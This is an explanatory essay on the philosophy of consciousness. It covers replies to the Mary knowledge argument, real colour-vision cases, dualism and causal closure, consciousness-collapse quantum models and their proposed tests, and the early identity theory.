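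A person can also be able to imagine a colour without knowing what it looks like, or the reverse. Earl Conee describes Martha, who is very good at visualising shades that lie between shades she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red, which she has never seen, is midway between burgundy red and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red, but she doesn't know what it is like to see it until she imagines it. A person who can't visualise colours still knows what green looks like while staring at something green. Paul Raymont adds that people can know what an experience is like when they first have it, before they have any memory of it. These cases make it hard to identify what Mary learns with any of Lewis's abilities, or with all of them together.

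Jackson has a different objection. Suppose Mary once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing her first tomato, she thinks she knows more about what other people experience, then remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. She seems to be wondering whether she has learned a fact about other people. She isn't wondering about her abilities, which stay the same throughout. Jackson admits he has no proof that she has learned such a fact, and claims only that his premises are highly plausible.

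The ability view also assumes that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is the case. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson deny this. They argue that knowing how to imagine red is knowing that a particular method is a way to imagine red, while thinking of that method practically, as someone who could use it would. If so, Mary gains factual knowledge. Yuri Cath replies that she may have known the same fact in the room, but only theoretically. This reply preserves physicalism but gives up Lewis's claim that she gains no factual knowledge.

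Conee proposes that Mary gains acquaintance, which he considers a third kind of knowledge besides knowing facts and knowing how to do things. Someone who has never been to a city may know a great deal about it and still not know the city. The most direct way to be aware of a quality is to experience it, and Mary had never experienced red. She could still have known every fact about that quality, including who experiences it and when.

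Acquaintance fits the case better than abilities do, since Martha isn't acquainted with cherry red until she pictures it. But Torin Alter and others reply that acquaintance makes new factual knowledge possible. Once Mary has seen red, she can think that tomatoes look like *this* to other people, which seems to be a truth she didn't know before. Brie Gertler adds that physicalists need to explain why having an experience is the most direct way to know its quality. She thinks dualists can explain this.

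### An old fact under a new concept

Most physicalists who discuss Mary accept that she gains factual knowledge but deny that the fact is new to her. An analogy is a man called John who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice. He has forgotten that he is John, so he may know that John is in Amsterdam without realising that *he* is there. When he finds out, he learns something, but arguably he hadn't missed any fact about where people are. Likewise, Mary might already know a physical fact about red experiences and come to know it again through a new concept, which she can acquire only by seeing red.

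The usual objection starts from the idea that people can have two concepts of one thing because they pick it out by two different properties. For example, people pick out Venus as the morning star by its being visible in the morning, and as the evening star by its being visible in the evening. Someone can therefore know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is. If Mary's two concepts work like this, she picks out red experiences by a physical property while she is in the room and by a different property after she leaves. The second property seems non-physical, so the original problem returns.

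Brian Loar answers that the new concept works without any such property. Having the concept means being able to recognise the experience when it occurs, and the experience itself triggers the recognition. The main question for this kind of physicalism is whether such a theory of phenomenal concepts can succeed. Philip Goff, who gives a similar argument about a blind neuroscientist, thinks the theory fails if the new concept reveals the whole nature of the experience, because if physicalism is true, Mary already knew that nature.

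Paul Churchland objected that the argument would also refute dualism, because Mary would still learn something on her release even if she had watched lectures by a dualist about qualia and the laws that govern them. Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could in principle tell her everything in the physicalist's story, but not everything about qualia.

This reply shows how much the argument about Mary depends on whether lectures can convey every physical fact. Owen Flanagan suggests that perhaps everything is physical, but the language of the physical sciences can't express all of it. Critics answer that it is then unclear what makes the facts it can't express physical. Alex Moran proposes that they are physical because they hold wholly in virtue of the facts of fundamental physics. Some philosophers therefore see Mary as a challenge to *objectivism*, the view that an objective description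 of the world could be complete, and not to physicalism as such. This reading is closer to Nagel's original point about the bat.

### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson eventually rejected his own conclusion. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues from the causes of Mary's knowledge. Seeing red leaves a memory trace that sustains her knowledge of what red is like, and Jackson thinks this change from ignorance to knowledge has a purely physical explanation. He also holds that people's opinions should not go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. He concludes that what Mary learns does not go beyond the physical.

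In 1982 he had tried to block this kind of reasoning with an example about newspapers. A report in one newspaper can be good evidence that another has printed a similar report, even though neither report caused the other. He later noticed that this works only because readers know that the event caused both reports, and they know this because of how newspapers in general have affected them. So the example still relies on causal links of the right kind.

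The causal argument is strong against people who believe, as Jackson did in 1982, that qualia have no physical effects. It doesn't refute interactionists, who think qualia help cause Mary's later beliefs, because Jackson just assumes that interactionism is false. It also doesn't show where the knowledge argument goes wrong, though it gives a reason to think that it does.

Jackson, in *Mind and Illusion*, tries to find the mistake. He argues that redness is a property the experience represents the tomato as having, not a property of the experience itself. A belief in fairies represents something non-physical, but we can explain the belief without adding fairies to physics. Similarly, if redness as we experience it has no place in physics, physicalists should say that nothing has that property.

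Jackson also explains why redness seems so simple. Detecting what edible things have in common, for example, usually requires collecting and comparing a lot of information about how surfaces reflect light. Colour vision provides such information at a glance, just as one look shows that an object is round. The information therefore seems to be about an intrinsic quality, and since no physical quality fits, people take that quality to be non-physical. On this account, Mary enters a new kind of representational state and gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine it. Jackson thus comes to agree with Lewis and Nemirow, though he says he can't see how anyone could have known they were right without this theory of experience.

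According to Closer to Truth, Alter objects that even if the felt character of experience is nothing more than its way of representing things, physicalists still face a representationalist version of the Mary case. Could she deduce, in her room, what it is like to represent something as red in that way? Jackson answers that a state will have a feel "for free" if its content is sufficiently rich and immediate and it plays the right role in forming beliefs, but someone persuaded by the original story will doubt this.

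### The nearest real cases

Knut Nordby was a Norwegian vision scientist who could not see colours because he had complete achromatopsia, an inherited condition in which the cones, the retinal cells used for colour and daylight vision, do not work. He saw with his rods, which other people rely on in dim light. He reports in *Vision in a Complete Achromat* that red looked nearly black to him, while blue and green were middling greys. As a child he memorised the colours of his clothes so that people would stop quizzing him. He once suspected that he could detect slight differences between hues, but when two colleagues tested him for a day, he did no better than chance, even using every trick he could think of.

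Nordby had a "thorough theoretical knowledge" of the physics of colour and the physiology of the receptors, but wrote that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". Jackson would predict the same of Mary in her room. Dennett could also accept Nordby's account, since Nordby knew only the unfinished vision science of his time.

Gene therapy has given some people with achromatopsia a little of the colour vision that Nordby lacked. In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023) studied four patients with faults in the CNGA3 gene, each treated in one eye. Standard clinical tests found no colour vision, but the patients kept saying that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different from before. The researchers therefore designed their own tests and compared each patient's two eyes. The lightness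 of different colours was generally similar in both eyes and matched what rods alone would produce, but the patients could detect a coloured stimulus only with the treated eye. They were slow to find one among other items, and slower when there were more items, which suggests that the colour did not stand out.

This testing took place one to three years after treatment and showed little sign that the brain was adapting to process more colour (Medical Xpress, 2023). One patient told McKyton that red seemed to be on a different level from the screen, "like a different dimension", according to Drug Discovery News. This experience may differ from the one other people have when they see red.

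Other trials have also had modest results. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, a 2024 review, describes a trial with 23 participants with faults in a related gene, CNGB3. Six had positive responses for colour vision, but there was no consistent pattern of benefit. Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2022) looked for changes in the brain. According to Pharmacy Times, they scanned four patients aged 10 to 15 after treatment in one eye, using stimuli designed to separate new cone signals from existing rod signals. They found signs of cone signals in the visual cortex of two patients.

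Fong, Doyle and colleagues produced a new colour experience in people with normal vision, as they report in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025). Human eyes have three types of cone, L, M and S, which respond most to long, medium and short wavelengths. Their sensitivities overlap, so any ordinary light that stimulates M cones also stimulates some of the others. The researchers avoided this problem by mapping 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each subject's retina, tracking the eye's movements, and aiming tiny doses of laser light at the M cones. They called the resulting colour "olo".

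Five subjects, three of them co-authors who did not know which condition they were seeing, made 222 colour matches. Every subject had to dilute olo with white light before it matched even the purest natural blue-green. They rated its saturation at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for near-monochromatic light of a similar hue. When the researchers aimed the laser two cones off target, the effect disappeared and subjects saw roughly the laser's ordinary colour. This control makes it very likely that the unusual cone signals produced the colour, even though the team estimated that two-thirds of the light captured by cones went to neighbouring cells.

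It is still disputed how new a colour olo is. The vision scientist John Mollon, in Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), calls it an unusually saturated teal, not a new hue. He thinks people could probably get a similar experience by staring at the complementary colour and then looking at blue-green light. Unlike Mary, the subjects had seen teal all their lives, so they could have formed some idea of olo by imagining a stronger teal.

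None of these cases tests Jackson's argument, because no subject had complete physical knowledge. A patient or scientist who is surprised by a colour may simply have known too little science. Physicalists and dualists both expect new signals from the eye to produce new experiences. They disagree about whether someone who knew all the physical facts could have worked out in advance what those experiences would be like, and about what that person would be missing if not. Even if a real Mary were surprised by her first tomato, this would not settle most of the dispute, since she might have gained an ability, an acquaintance, a new concept or a non-physical fact. It would be more informative if she said that the tomato looked just as she had expected and could show how she had deduced it.

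## Dualism and the evidence from physics

Jackson gave up his own argument partly because he came to think that Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes. Dualists have long faced a related difficulty, which Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised in a letter to Descartes in May 1643. Descartes believed that the mind thinks but takes up no space. As far as Elisabeth could tell, a body moves because something pushes it, and pushing requires contact or a surface with some shape. She asked how a mind that has no surface and can't touch anything could move a body.

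Descartes replied that people readily suppose that heaviness moves a stone downwards, without thinking that it does so by pressing a surface against the stone. Elisabeth wrote back that she found it easier to believe that the soul has matter and extension than that something immaterial can move a body.

Modern dualists usually answer her by questioning how well anyone understands physical causes. Chalmers points out that Newton's theory of gravitation includes no mechanism by which one mass attracts another. If a basic law is enough for gravity, it may be enough for minds too. *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (Mørch 2023) describes a harder version of the problem. Suppose that causes work by transferring energy, and that physical things are made of energy rather than merely having it. A body that acted on a mind would then transfer part of itself to the mind, which would become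 partly physical. Dualists can reject either assumption. Against the first, they can point out that a plant can die because nobody watered it, even though the lack of water transfers no energy to the plant.

Elisabeth's question therefore doesn't show that interaction is impossible. The more influential objection today is that scientists have found no sign of it.

### Substances, properties and laws

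Substance dualists such as Descartes hold that mind and body are two different kinds of thing. Property dualists hold that a single thing, such as a living brain, can have two basic kinds of property. On their view, a brain has physical properties such as mass and electric charge, and it also has feelings that do not consist in any arrangement of those physical properties. According to Mørch, John Locke may have been the first to consider this possibility, when he wondered whether matter could think.

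Property dualists can more easily explain why experiences seem to occur only in creatures with brains, since they can say that experiential properties must belong to something physical. Substance dualists can more easily allow for life after death. Some also argue that only a single, indivisible subject could unite the sights, sounds and thoughts a person has at one moment, though others think relations among the experiences are enough.

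Both kinds of dualist rely on psychophysical laws, which are basic laws of nature that connect physical states with experiences. One might be that anyone whose nervous system is in a certain state feels a burning pain. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, compare this with Newton's law that a given mass comes with a given gravitational field. Dualists do not expect anyone to derive psychophysical laws from physics. They also think these laws could have been different, which is why they can accept that zombies are metaphysically possible without expecting any to exist.

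These laws allow dualists to accept what neuroscientists discover about how the brain affects experience. In the nineteenth century an accident drove a metal rod through the brain of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, and his personality changed radically. Anaesthetics, tumours and electrical stimulation also change what people feel. Physicalists argue that the simplest explanation is that experiences are brain states, since that requires no extra laws. Dualists can agree that this is simpler, but they reply that simplicity only matters when choosing between theories that fit all the data, and they think physicalism doesn't fit the epistemic gap. Their reply therefore depends on the arguments that the gap refutes physicalism.

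### The causal argument

The main argument for physicalism concerns influence in the other direction, from experience to the body. It starts from four claims, each of which has some appeal:

1. Experiences cause actions.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Actions do not systematically have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Experiences are not physical.

These claims cannot all be true. Suppose someone stubs a toe and hops because it hurts. Hopping is a physical event, so if causal closure (the second claim) is true, physical events in the nerves and muscles were enough to cause it. If the pain was not one of those events, either it did not cause the hopping or the hopping had two sufficient causes.

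Physicalists conclude that the pain was physical. Epiphenomenalists deny that it caused the hopping, and interactionists deny causal closure. Russellian monists hope to avoid the choice by making experience part of the inner nature of physical causes. Mørch thinks the causal argument is the strongest argument for physicalism. Many philosophers find this argument so strong that they assume the arguments about zombies and Mary contain a mistake, even if they can't say what it is.

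A few dualists accept that actions have two causes, each sufficient by itself. This sometimes happens in ordinary life, as when two bullets hit someone at once and either would have been fatal. But on this view it must happen with every action that an experience causes. The experience must also never act alone when the physical cause fails, because that would break causal closure. Mørch objects that there is no reason to expect psychophysical laws to match physical laws so exactly, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they did.

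### The evidence for closure

Closure is an empirical claim, and many scientists once rejected it. The philosopher David Papineau has traced how opinion changed. In Descartes's physics the total quantity of motion stayed constant, but this quantity did not depend on direction, so a mind could have steered particles in the brain without altering the total. Leibniz's laws of motion did take direction into account, and they seemed to leave no way for the mind to affect how matter moves. Newton's physics again allowed for mental influence because it set no limit on the kinds of force that could exist, and many later scientists believed in special vital or mental forces. The discovery in the nineteenth century that energy is conserved restricted such forces but did not rule them out.

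People still commonly argue that energy conservation rules out any influence from a non-physical mind, because such an influence would add energy to the brain. Mørch mentions one reply, that a mind might pass on only energy it had previously received from the brain. A more basic problem comes from a proof the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918, which links conservation laws to symmetries. It shows that energy is conserved in a system if the laws governing the system are the same at all times. If a mind acted on a brain at a particular moment, the brain would follow different physical rules then than at other times, and Noether's theorem would no longer imply that the brain's energy is conserved. Someone who insists that energy must be conserved in the brain is therefore already assuming that nothing outside physics acts on it.

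Physiology provides better evidence for closure. When someone moves an arm out of a painful position, researchers can describe how the position stimulates nerves, electrical signals travel to the brain, neurons release transmitters and a returning signal contracts the muscles. Papineau argues that scientists' strongest reason to accept closure was that twentieth-century work of this kind found no special forces in the body. Mørch agrees that this evidence is more decisive than the argument from energy, but adds that nobody has mapped every physical detail of the brain, so the conclusion generalises from the events researchers have examined.

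How much this rules out depends on the size of the supposed effect. The physicist Adrian Kent is open to new laws involving consciousness, but in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) he accepts that current physics describes living creatures very well and that any new effects would have to be very subtle. Chalmers notes that no experiment has ruled out such effects, and that physicists could in principle add a mental force to the four known basic forces. That would be a major revision of physics with no direct evidence in its favour. The evidence for closure is strong enough that interactionists need to explain where in the brain the effects they propose occur and why nobody has noticed them.

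### Experience as an effect only

Epiphenomenalists avoid this burden by accepting closure. They think psychophysical laws run only from the brain to experience. In 1874 the biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam engine, which accompanies the engine's work without helping to drive it.

Epiphenomenalism implies that pain does not make anyone pull a hand out of a flame. Chalmers argues on the epiphenomenalist's behalf that people only observe one thing regularly following another. On this view, the brain state that moves the hand also produces the pain, so people would believe that pain moves hands even if it didn't. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that if his wanting was not responsible for his reaching, then "it's the end of the world". Mørch takes this seriously as a point about how people understand their lives, because if epiphenomenalism were true they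 would be more like the audience of a film than actors in it. This gives people a reason to hope that epiphenomenalism is false, but it is not evidence against it.

A trait that doesn't help an animal survive can still evolve as a by-product of one that does. Some critics overlook this when they argue that consciousness could not have evolved if it had no effects. Jackson, when he was still an epiphenomenalist, gave the example of a polar bear's coat. Its weight slows the bear down, but natural selection favoured warmth and the weight came with it. Experience might similarly be a by-product of useful brain states.

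William James published a better objection in 1879 and developed it in 1890. He asked why experiences match their circumstances. Burning and suffocation harm the body and feel unpleasant, while eating when hungry benefits it and feels pleasant. If pain makes creatures avoid what causes it, natural selection can explain the match, because creatures that enjoyed being burned would have been less likely to survive. If feelings have no effects, swapping pleasure and pain would leave behaviour unchanged, so natural selection could not have favoured the match.

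Epiphenomenalists can answer that pain is a by-product of whatever brain states cause avoidance. Natural selection then ensures that harmful things trigger those states, and pain follows. This explains the match between pain and harm only by assuming a convenient law that those states produce pain, when they might have produced pleasure. But William Robinson and Joseph Corabi, whose work Mørch discusses, argue that the rival views have the same problem. Interactionists must assume a law that pain causes avoidance rather than pursuit, and physicalists must assume that the brain states that cause avoidance constitute pain rather than pleasure.

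James's objection extends beyond pleasure and pain. People who experience red tend to say that they see red, and people who intend to raise an arm usually do. The philosophers Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett call this fit psychophysical harmony. Chalmers grants that it looks like a lucky coincidence if epiphenomenalism is true, because different psychophysical laws could have given creatures with the same physical history wildly unsuitable experiences. An epiphenomenalist could argue that the actual laws are somehow the most natural ones, but Chalmers thinks this claim needs a lot of defence.

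Robinson and Corabi's reply is convincing against interactionists who treat the effects of pain as one more basic law, but less so against functionalists, who define pain partly by its tendency to cause avoidance and so have no coincidence to explain. An interactionist might also say that something about how pain feels makes avoidance the fitting response, but would then have to explain how a feeling can determine which way a muscle moves. Kent, who accepts James's argument, admits that he is still struggling to sketch a theory in which experience has effects and that also explains why it is so well adapted. Harmony is therefore a problem for most views that separate how an experience feels from what it does, not only for epiphenomenalism.

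Epiphenomenalists also have to explain how anyone knows about experiences that have no effects. Chalmers suggests that when someone believes they are having a red experience, the experience is part of the belief, so no information has to pass from one to the other. That may be enough to justify the belief, but if epiphenomenalism is true, a person's pain still plays no part in making them say they are in pain, which Chalmers admits is at least strange.

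### New forces in complex things

Interactionists can deny closure without mentioning minds at first. Strong emergentists hold that when matter reaches a certain complexity, it begins to behave in ways that do not follow from the laws governing its parts. Broad, who defended this position in 1925, thought chemistry was full of examples. Chemists knew a great deal about sodium and chlorine, but as far as he could see, nobody could have deduced from this how common salt would behave. He concluded that some basic laws probably apply only to compounds. If salt has new laws, it is not far-fetched to suggest that brains do too, and that experience is involved in them.

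Within two years physicists began to make the deductions that Broad thought impossible. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the new quantum mechanics to two hydrogen atoms. They calculated that when the atoms are close together and their electrons have opposite spins, the pair has less energy than the separate atoms, so the atoms stay bound. The calculation used only the ordinary electrical forces among the electrons and nuclei and the quantum rules for how electrons behave. Other researchers extended this approach to larger molecules, and biologists later explained heredity by the chemistry of DNA. Emergentists lost their best examples of new forces, though nobody had found a contradiction in their view.

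Quantum chemistry weakened Broad's case for new forces more than his case for an epistemic gap, because it did not affect his other example, the archangel who could not predict the smell of ammonia.

Some philosophers of science, including Nancy Cartwright and Carl Gillett, still regard strong emergence as an open possibility. Mørch points out that this wouldn't automatically help dualists. A new law governing neurons might be a law of biology that has nothing to do with experience. Most supporters of strong emergence also expect to find it in molecules or bacteria and plant cells. A dualist would then have to say that experience has effects in those things too, or explain why emergence has a mental cause in brains and a physical cause everywhere else.

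### Choosing between quantum outcomes

Other interactionists look for a place in existing physics where the mind could affect matter. In quantum mechanics, a wave function describes a system such as an electron, often as a superposition, or combination, of several possible positions. The wave function usually changes smoothly and predictably, following Schrödinger's equation. But whenever someone measures the electron's position, they find it in one place. On the traditional account, the wave function has collapsed to one of the possibilities. The Born rule gives the probability of each result, but nothing in the theory determines which one occurs.

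A mind might choose the results of random quantum events in the brain. The neuroscientist John Eccles and the philosopher Karl Popper defended a view of this kind in 1977. One difficulty is that a neuron contains an enormous number of particles, whose individual randomness mostly averages out. If each particle has a 20% chance of being in a certain region, close to 20% of a large number of particles will be there. A mind could have more influence if the brain amplified single quantum events, or if whole groups of molecules stayed in a coordinated superposition. Researchers disagree about how much the brain amplifies quantum events, and the standard view is that brains are too "warm, wet and noisy" for such large superpositions to last.

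Even if the brain did contain suitable events, a mind that chose their results would probably change how often each result occurred. If the Born rule gives a certain neuron a 50% chance of firing, but a person's intention makes it fire most of the time, then the rule is wrong about that neuron. Intentions could happen to produce exactly the frequencies the rule predicts, but this would be as strange a coincidence as the one that makes double causation implausible. Interactionists can say that the Born rule does not hold in conscious brains, but there is currently no evidence for that.

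### Consciousness as the cause of collapse

Consciousness might instead cause collapse without influencing the result. Textbooks usually present collapse as happening when someone makes a measurement, but physicists have no agreed definition of a measurement, a difficulty known as the measurement problem. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle in a sealed laboratory. A friend who obeys Schrödinger's equation would end up in a superposition of having seen two different results. Wigner found this absurd because it implied that his friend had been in "suspended animation" until someone asked what had happened. He suggested that a conscious being must play a different role in physics from an unconscious instrument.

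Chalmers and McQueen think critics have been too quick to dismiss the idea that consciousness causes quantum collapse. Philosophers reject interactionism because physics seems to leave no gap for the mind to fill, while many physicists reject collapse by consciousness because it is dualistic. Both objections lose their force if there are independent grounds for dualism and collapse is a real gap. In some accounts of quantum mechanics, however, collapse has another trigger or never happens. Chalmers and McQueen say they are exploring their proposal, not endorsing it, and have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, which has no collapse. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, recall that Chalmers once warned against linking consciousness and quantum mechanics just because both are mysterious.

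In the simplest version of the proposal, consciousness can never be in a superposition. Suppose an electron is in a superposition of two positions and an unconscious device measures it. The device joins the superposition, with its pointer in two positions at once. When a person looks at the pointer, the superposition spreads to the eye and then to the early visual parts of the brain. If it then spread to the neural correlate of the person's experience, the person would see two different results at once. Because experience cannot be in a superposition, the superposition collapses at that point, and the electron, the pointer and the brain each take on one definite state.

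This version would prevent experience from changing. A system that evolves under Schrödinger's equation cannot jump from one definite state to another, because it has to pass through superpositions of the two. Forbidding those superpositions has the same effect as measuring the system continuously, and frequent measurement is known to keep a quantum system in the same state, which is called the quantum Zeno effect.

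Imagine a system that, if left alone, would change from one state to another in exactly one second. If someone measures it *n* times at equal intervals during that second, the chance of finding it in its original state every time is [cos²(90°/*n*)]*ⁿ*. This is about 78% for 10 measurements, 98% for 100 and 99.8% for 1,000, and it approaches 100% as the measurements become continuous. By the same reasoning, if consciousness could never be in a superposition, nobody could wake from a nap, and a universe that began without consciousness would never acquire any. Chalmers and McQueen (2022), in *Zeno Goes to Copenhagen*, argue that the same problem threatens almost every theory in which measurement causes collapse.

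They propose that experience can enter superpositions, but that these are unstable. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, who compared gradual collapse to gambling. Two players start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar on each toss of a coin until one has all the money. The player who starts with $60 wins 60% of the time. Similarly, the weights of the states in a superposition fluctuate until one state has all the weight, and each state's chance of ending up with it equals that state's initial weight, as the Born rule requires. The process can be fast for large superpositions and slow for small ones. It must be slow enough to avoid the Zeno effect but fast enough for measurements to have definite results.

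The proposal also requires a precise account of which physical states go with which experiences. Chalmers and McQueen borrow this from integrated information theory, which assigns a physical system both an amount of consciousness and a mathematical structure that represents its experience. *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (Okon and Sebastián 2018) develops a related model in which the amount of consciousness resists superposition. Chalmers and McQueen object that two different experiences can involve the same amount of consciousness, so a viewer looking at a screen in a superposition of green and blue could remain in a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. They therefore make the whole structure resist superposition, so that the collapse rate depends on how different the experiences are.

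### What the model gives the dualist

The model gives interactionists a limited causal role for experience that does not alter the probabilities of quantum mechanics. Consciousness causes one possibility to become actual, but which one is a matter of chance. If some unconscious property caused collapse instead, people would be just as likely to act intelligently or to say that they are conscious. Chalmers and McQueen accept most of this objection, but reply that in the actual world consciousness would still make behaviour definite, and that it isn't clear why anyone needs more than that. The model is likely to disappoint anyone who wants pain to explain why people avoid flames, rather than just why they do one thing or another, and for the same reason it does little to answer James.

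The revised model also undermines part of its own motivation. Wigner appealed to consciousness because he thought a superposition of experiences was absurd, but the model requires such superpositions. These superpositions can't be like double vision, which is a single ordinary experience that people can report. Chalmers and McQueen favour the idea that a superposition of experiences is an unfamiliar kind of experience, too brief or slight for anyone to notice, though they consider this a significant drawback.

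### Tests on quantum computers

The model has the advantage that its predictions can differ from those of standard quantum mechanics. Two states in a superposition can interfere with each other, as in the double-slit experiment, and collapse destroys the interference. If researchers put a conscious system into a superposition of different experiences and found full interference, they would have evidence that consciousness does not cause rapid collapse. When Chalmers and McQueen wrote, the largest objects that had shown interference were molecules of around 2,000 atoms. That result counts against any view that simple properties such as mass or position involve experience and quickly cause collapse.

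Integrated information theory would allow much smaller tests, because it attributes a little consciousness to some very simple systems. One is a dyad, a pair of elements that swap their values at every step. If each element can be 0 or 1, the dyad has four states, and on the version of the theory that Chalmers and McQueen use, each state corresponds to a different experience. A quantum computer might put a dyad into a superposition of two of these states. If the superposition lasted, it would refute the combination of that version of the theory with rapid collapse.

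A 2016 experiment came close to what Chalmers and McQueen need. Researchers built a quantum Fredkin gate, in which a control bit determines whether two other bits swap values. They put the control bit into a superposition, and the results indicated that this put the other two into a superposition of swapping and not swapping. But the two bits did not feed back into each other, so integrated information theory does not appear to count them as conscious, and the experiment did not test the proposal. Chalmers and McQueen suggest using a pair of trapped ions with the right kind of feedback.

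McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, give a blueprint for a circuit called Schrödinger's dyad. Two photons travel through optical cables that cross and loop back, and the direction in which each photon vibrates stands for 0 or 1. The paper, revised in March 2026, describes what the circuit would do but does not report an experiment. It is also unclear whether the circuit would count as conscious. If its elements are the photons, each keeps its own value and nothing is integrated, but if they are the two places that the photons pass through, each place affects the other. McQueen and colleagues prefer to count places, because they hold that the correct description is the one that yields more integrated information.

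They also show that it is difficult to make the collapse rate depend only on how different two experiences are. In the simplest kind of collapse equation, a single operator assigns a number to each state, and a superposition of two states fades at a rate proportional to the square of the difference between their numbers. For the dyad, states that differ in one element should have numbers close together, and states that differ in both should have numbers further apart. If (0,1) and (1,0) are equally far from (0,0), they must be on opposite sides of it on the number line, since they also have to be far from each other. For (1,1) to be equally close to both, it must then have the same number as (0,0), even though those two states differ in both elements and should be far apart.

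Any choice of numbers therefore distorts some of the rates. McQueen and colleagues try 2, 0, 4 and 6 for the states (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The superposition of (0,1) with (1,1) then fades nine times as fast as the superposition of (0,1) with (0,0), although the two experiences differ by the same amount in both pairs. Adding more operators solves the problem but makes the theory much more complicated. By Chalmers and McQueen's formula, a system of two elements needs 96 operators, and one of ten elements needs more than two billion. The newest version of integrated information theory doesn't avoid this growth, and it assigns the same experience to all four states of the dyad. On that version, Schrödinger's dyad would not be a superposition of different experiences, so its survival would not count against collapse by consciousness.

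Defenders could also keep the model after a negative result by saying that collapse is slow, or that only more complex systems are conscious. A more direct test would put a person, isolated from the environment, into a superposition of two experiences and look for interference. Chalmers and McQueen call this far-fetched. They think it might one day be more feasible to simulate a whole brain on a quantum computer, though the simulation might lack some biological feature that matters. Kent lists other proposals, including searches for anomalous outputs from quantum computers and experiments in which widely separated people observe linked particles directly. Kent puts the probability that there are new physical laws connected with consciousness at 0.2, which is higher than many physicists would put it.

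A positive result would be a major discovery and would weaken the case for closure as physicists now understand the physical world, but it would not establish dualism. If conscious brains turned out to cause collapse, physicalists could say that the neural correlate of consciousness causes it and that experience is identical with that correlate. Chalmers and McQueen accept that no experiment could separate this hypothesis from theirs if the correlation is perfect. They prefer to say that experience itself causes collapse, because a basic law should involve a basic property and because this gives experience a role in action. But only someone who already doubts that experience is physical has reason to treat it as a basic property, and physicalists can explain its role in action just by identifying it with its neural correlate.

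## Physicalism and the apparent gap

In the 1950s a few philosophers and psychologists began to argue that an experience is a process in the brain, a view called the identity theory. Many people then thought one objection to it was decisive. People can describe their aches accurately without knowing that they have brains, and they can say without contradiction that someone is in pain while nothing is happening in that person's head. The objectors concluded that an ache and a brain process must be two things, however closely they are correlated.

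### Lightning and electric charges

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place replied that the objectors had confused two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" gives a definition, while "His table is an old packing case" says what the table consists of, which someone has to look at the table to find out. "Table" and "packing case" have unrelated meanings, but here they refer to the same object. Place thought that "consciousness is a process in the brain" also says what something consists of, so only research could show whether it is true.

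Place compared consciousness with lightning, which is a motion of electric charges. Looking harder at the flash does not reveal the charges, and attending harder to an ache does not reveal nerve impulses. Place still needed a reason to say that the ache and the brain process are one event rather than two that always occur together. The height of the tide, for example, varies with the phases of the moon, but a record of the tides is not a record of the moon. He argued that the moving charges explain why people see a flash, so physicists and onlookers are observing the same event. By the same test, an ache is a brain process if that process explains what people report about the ache.

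Neuroscientists can work towards passing this test, but it may be too easy. Explaining reports is one of the easy problems, and an epiphenomenalist can agree that brain processes explain everything people say about their aches.

Place also described the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of treating a report of an experience as a description of an inner object. Someone who stares at a bright red light and looks away may see a green after-image, although nothing in the room or the brain is green. Place argued that they are reporting the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light, so there is no need to suppose that a green object exists in some private inner space. Physicalists still have to say what that experience is.

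The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who developed the theory, discusses eight objections to it in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). He says he is least confident in his reply to one suggested by Max Black. According to this objection, even if the experience of a yellow after-image is a brain process, people must identify it by some property, such as its yellowish quality, and that property seems non-physical. Smart replied that reports of experience are "topic-neutral". A person who reports an orange after-image means roughly that something is going on in them that is like what goes on when they really see an orange. The report does not specify whether what is going on is physical. Similarly, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly report that someone is in the room when that someone is the doctor.

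Smart's reply requires that people can tell that two experiences are alike without being able to say how. He wasn't sure they can. Even if they can, the reply seems to leave something out, because a person who sees orange appears to know what the likeness is, and Mary appears to learn this.

### The case from simplicity

Smart identified experiences with brain processes, rather than saying that the two always occur together, mainly because this was simpler. Scientists were explaining more and more of what living things do by the arrangement of their physical parts. If sensations were an exception, there would have to be extra basic laws, each connecting an experience with a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons. The basic laws physicists have found concern simple things, such as particles. Smart borrowed the philosopher Herbert Feigl's phrase "nomological danglers" for sensations that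 would be tied to the rest of nature by these extra laws.

Smart compared dualism with the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who believed that God created the earth about 4000 BC with fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute this theory, but scientists reject it because it leaves millions of facts unexplained. Smart thought that no experiment could decide between physicalism and epiphenomenalism either, but that simplicity overwhelmingly favoured physicalism.

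The philosopher Hilary Putnam later rejected the identity theory, but his paper *The Nature of Mental States* explains well what an identity achieves, using the example of light. If light merely accompanied electromagnetic radiation, one could ask what light is and why it accompanies the radiation, but those questions don't arise if light is the radiation. An identity theorist can give the same answer when Levine asks why a certain brain state comes with pain.

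Smart made his argument conditional on there being no compelling philosophical argument for dualism, and he called his starting point "largely a confession of faith". So his argument shows that physicalism should be the default, but it can't show that the zombie and Mary arguments fail.

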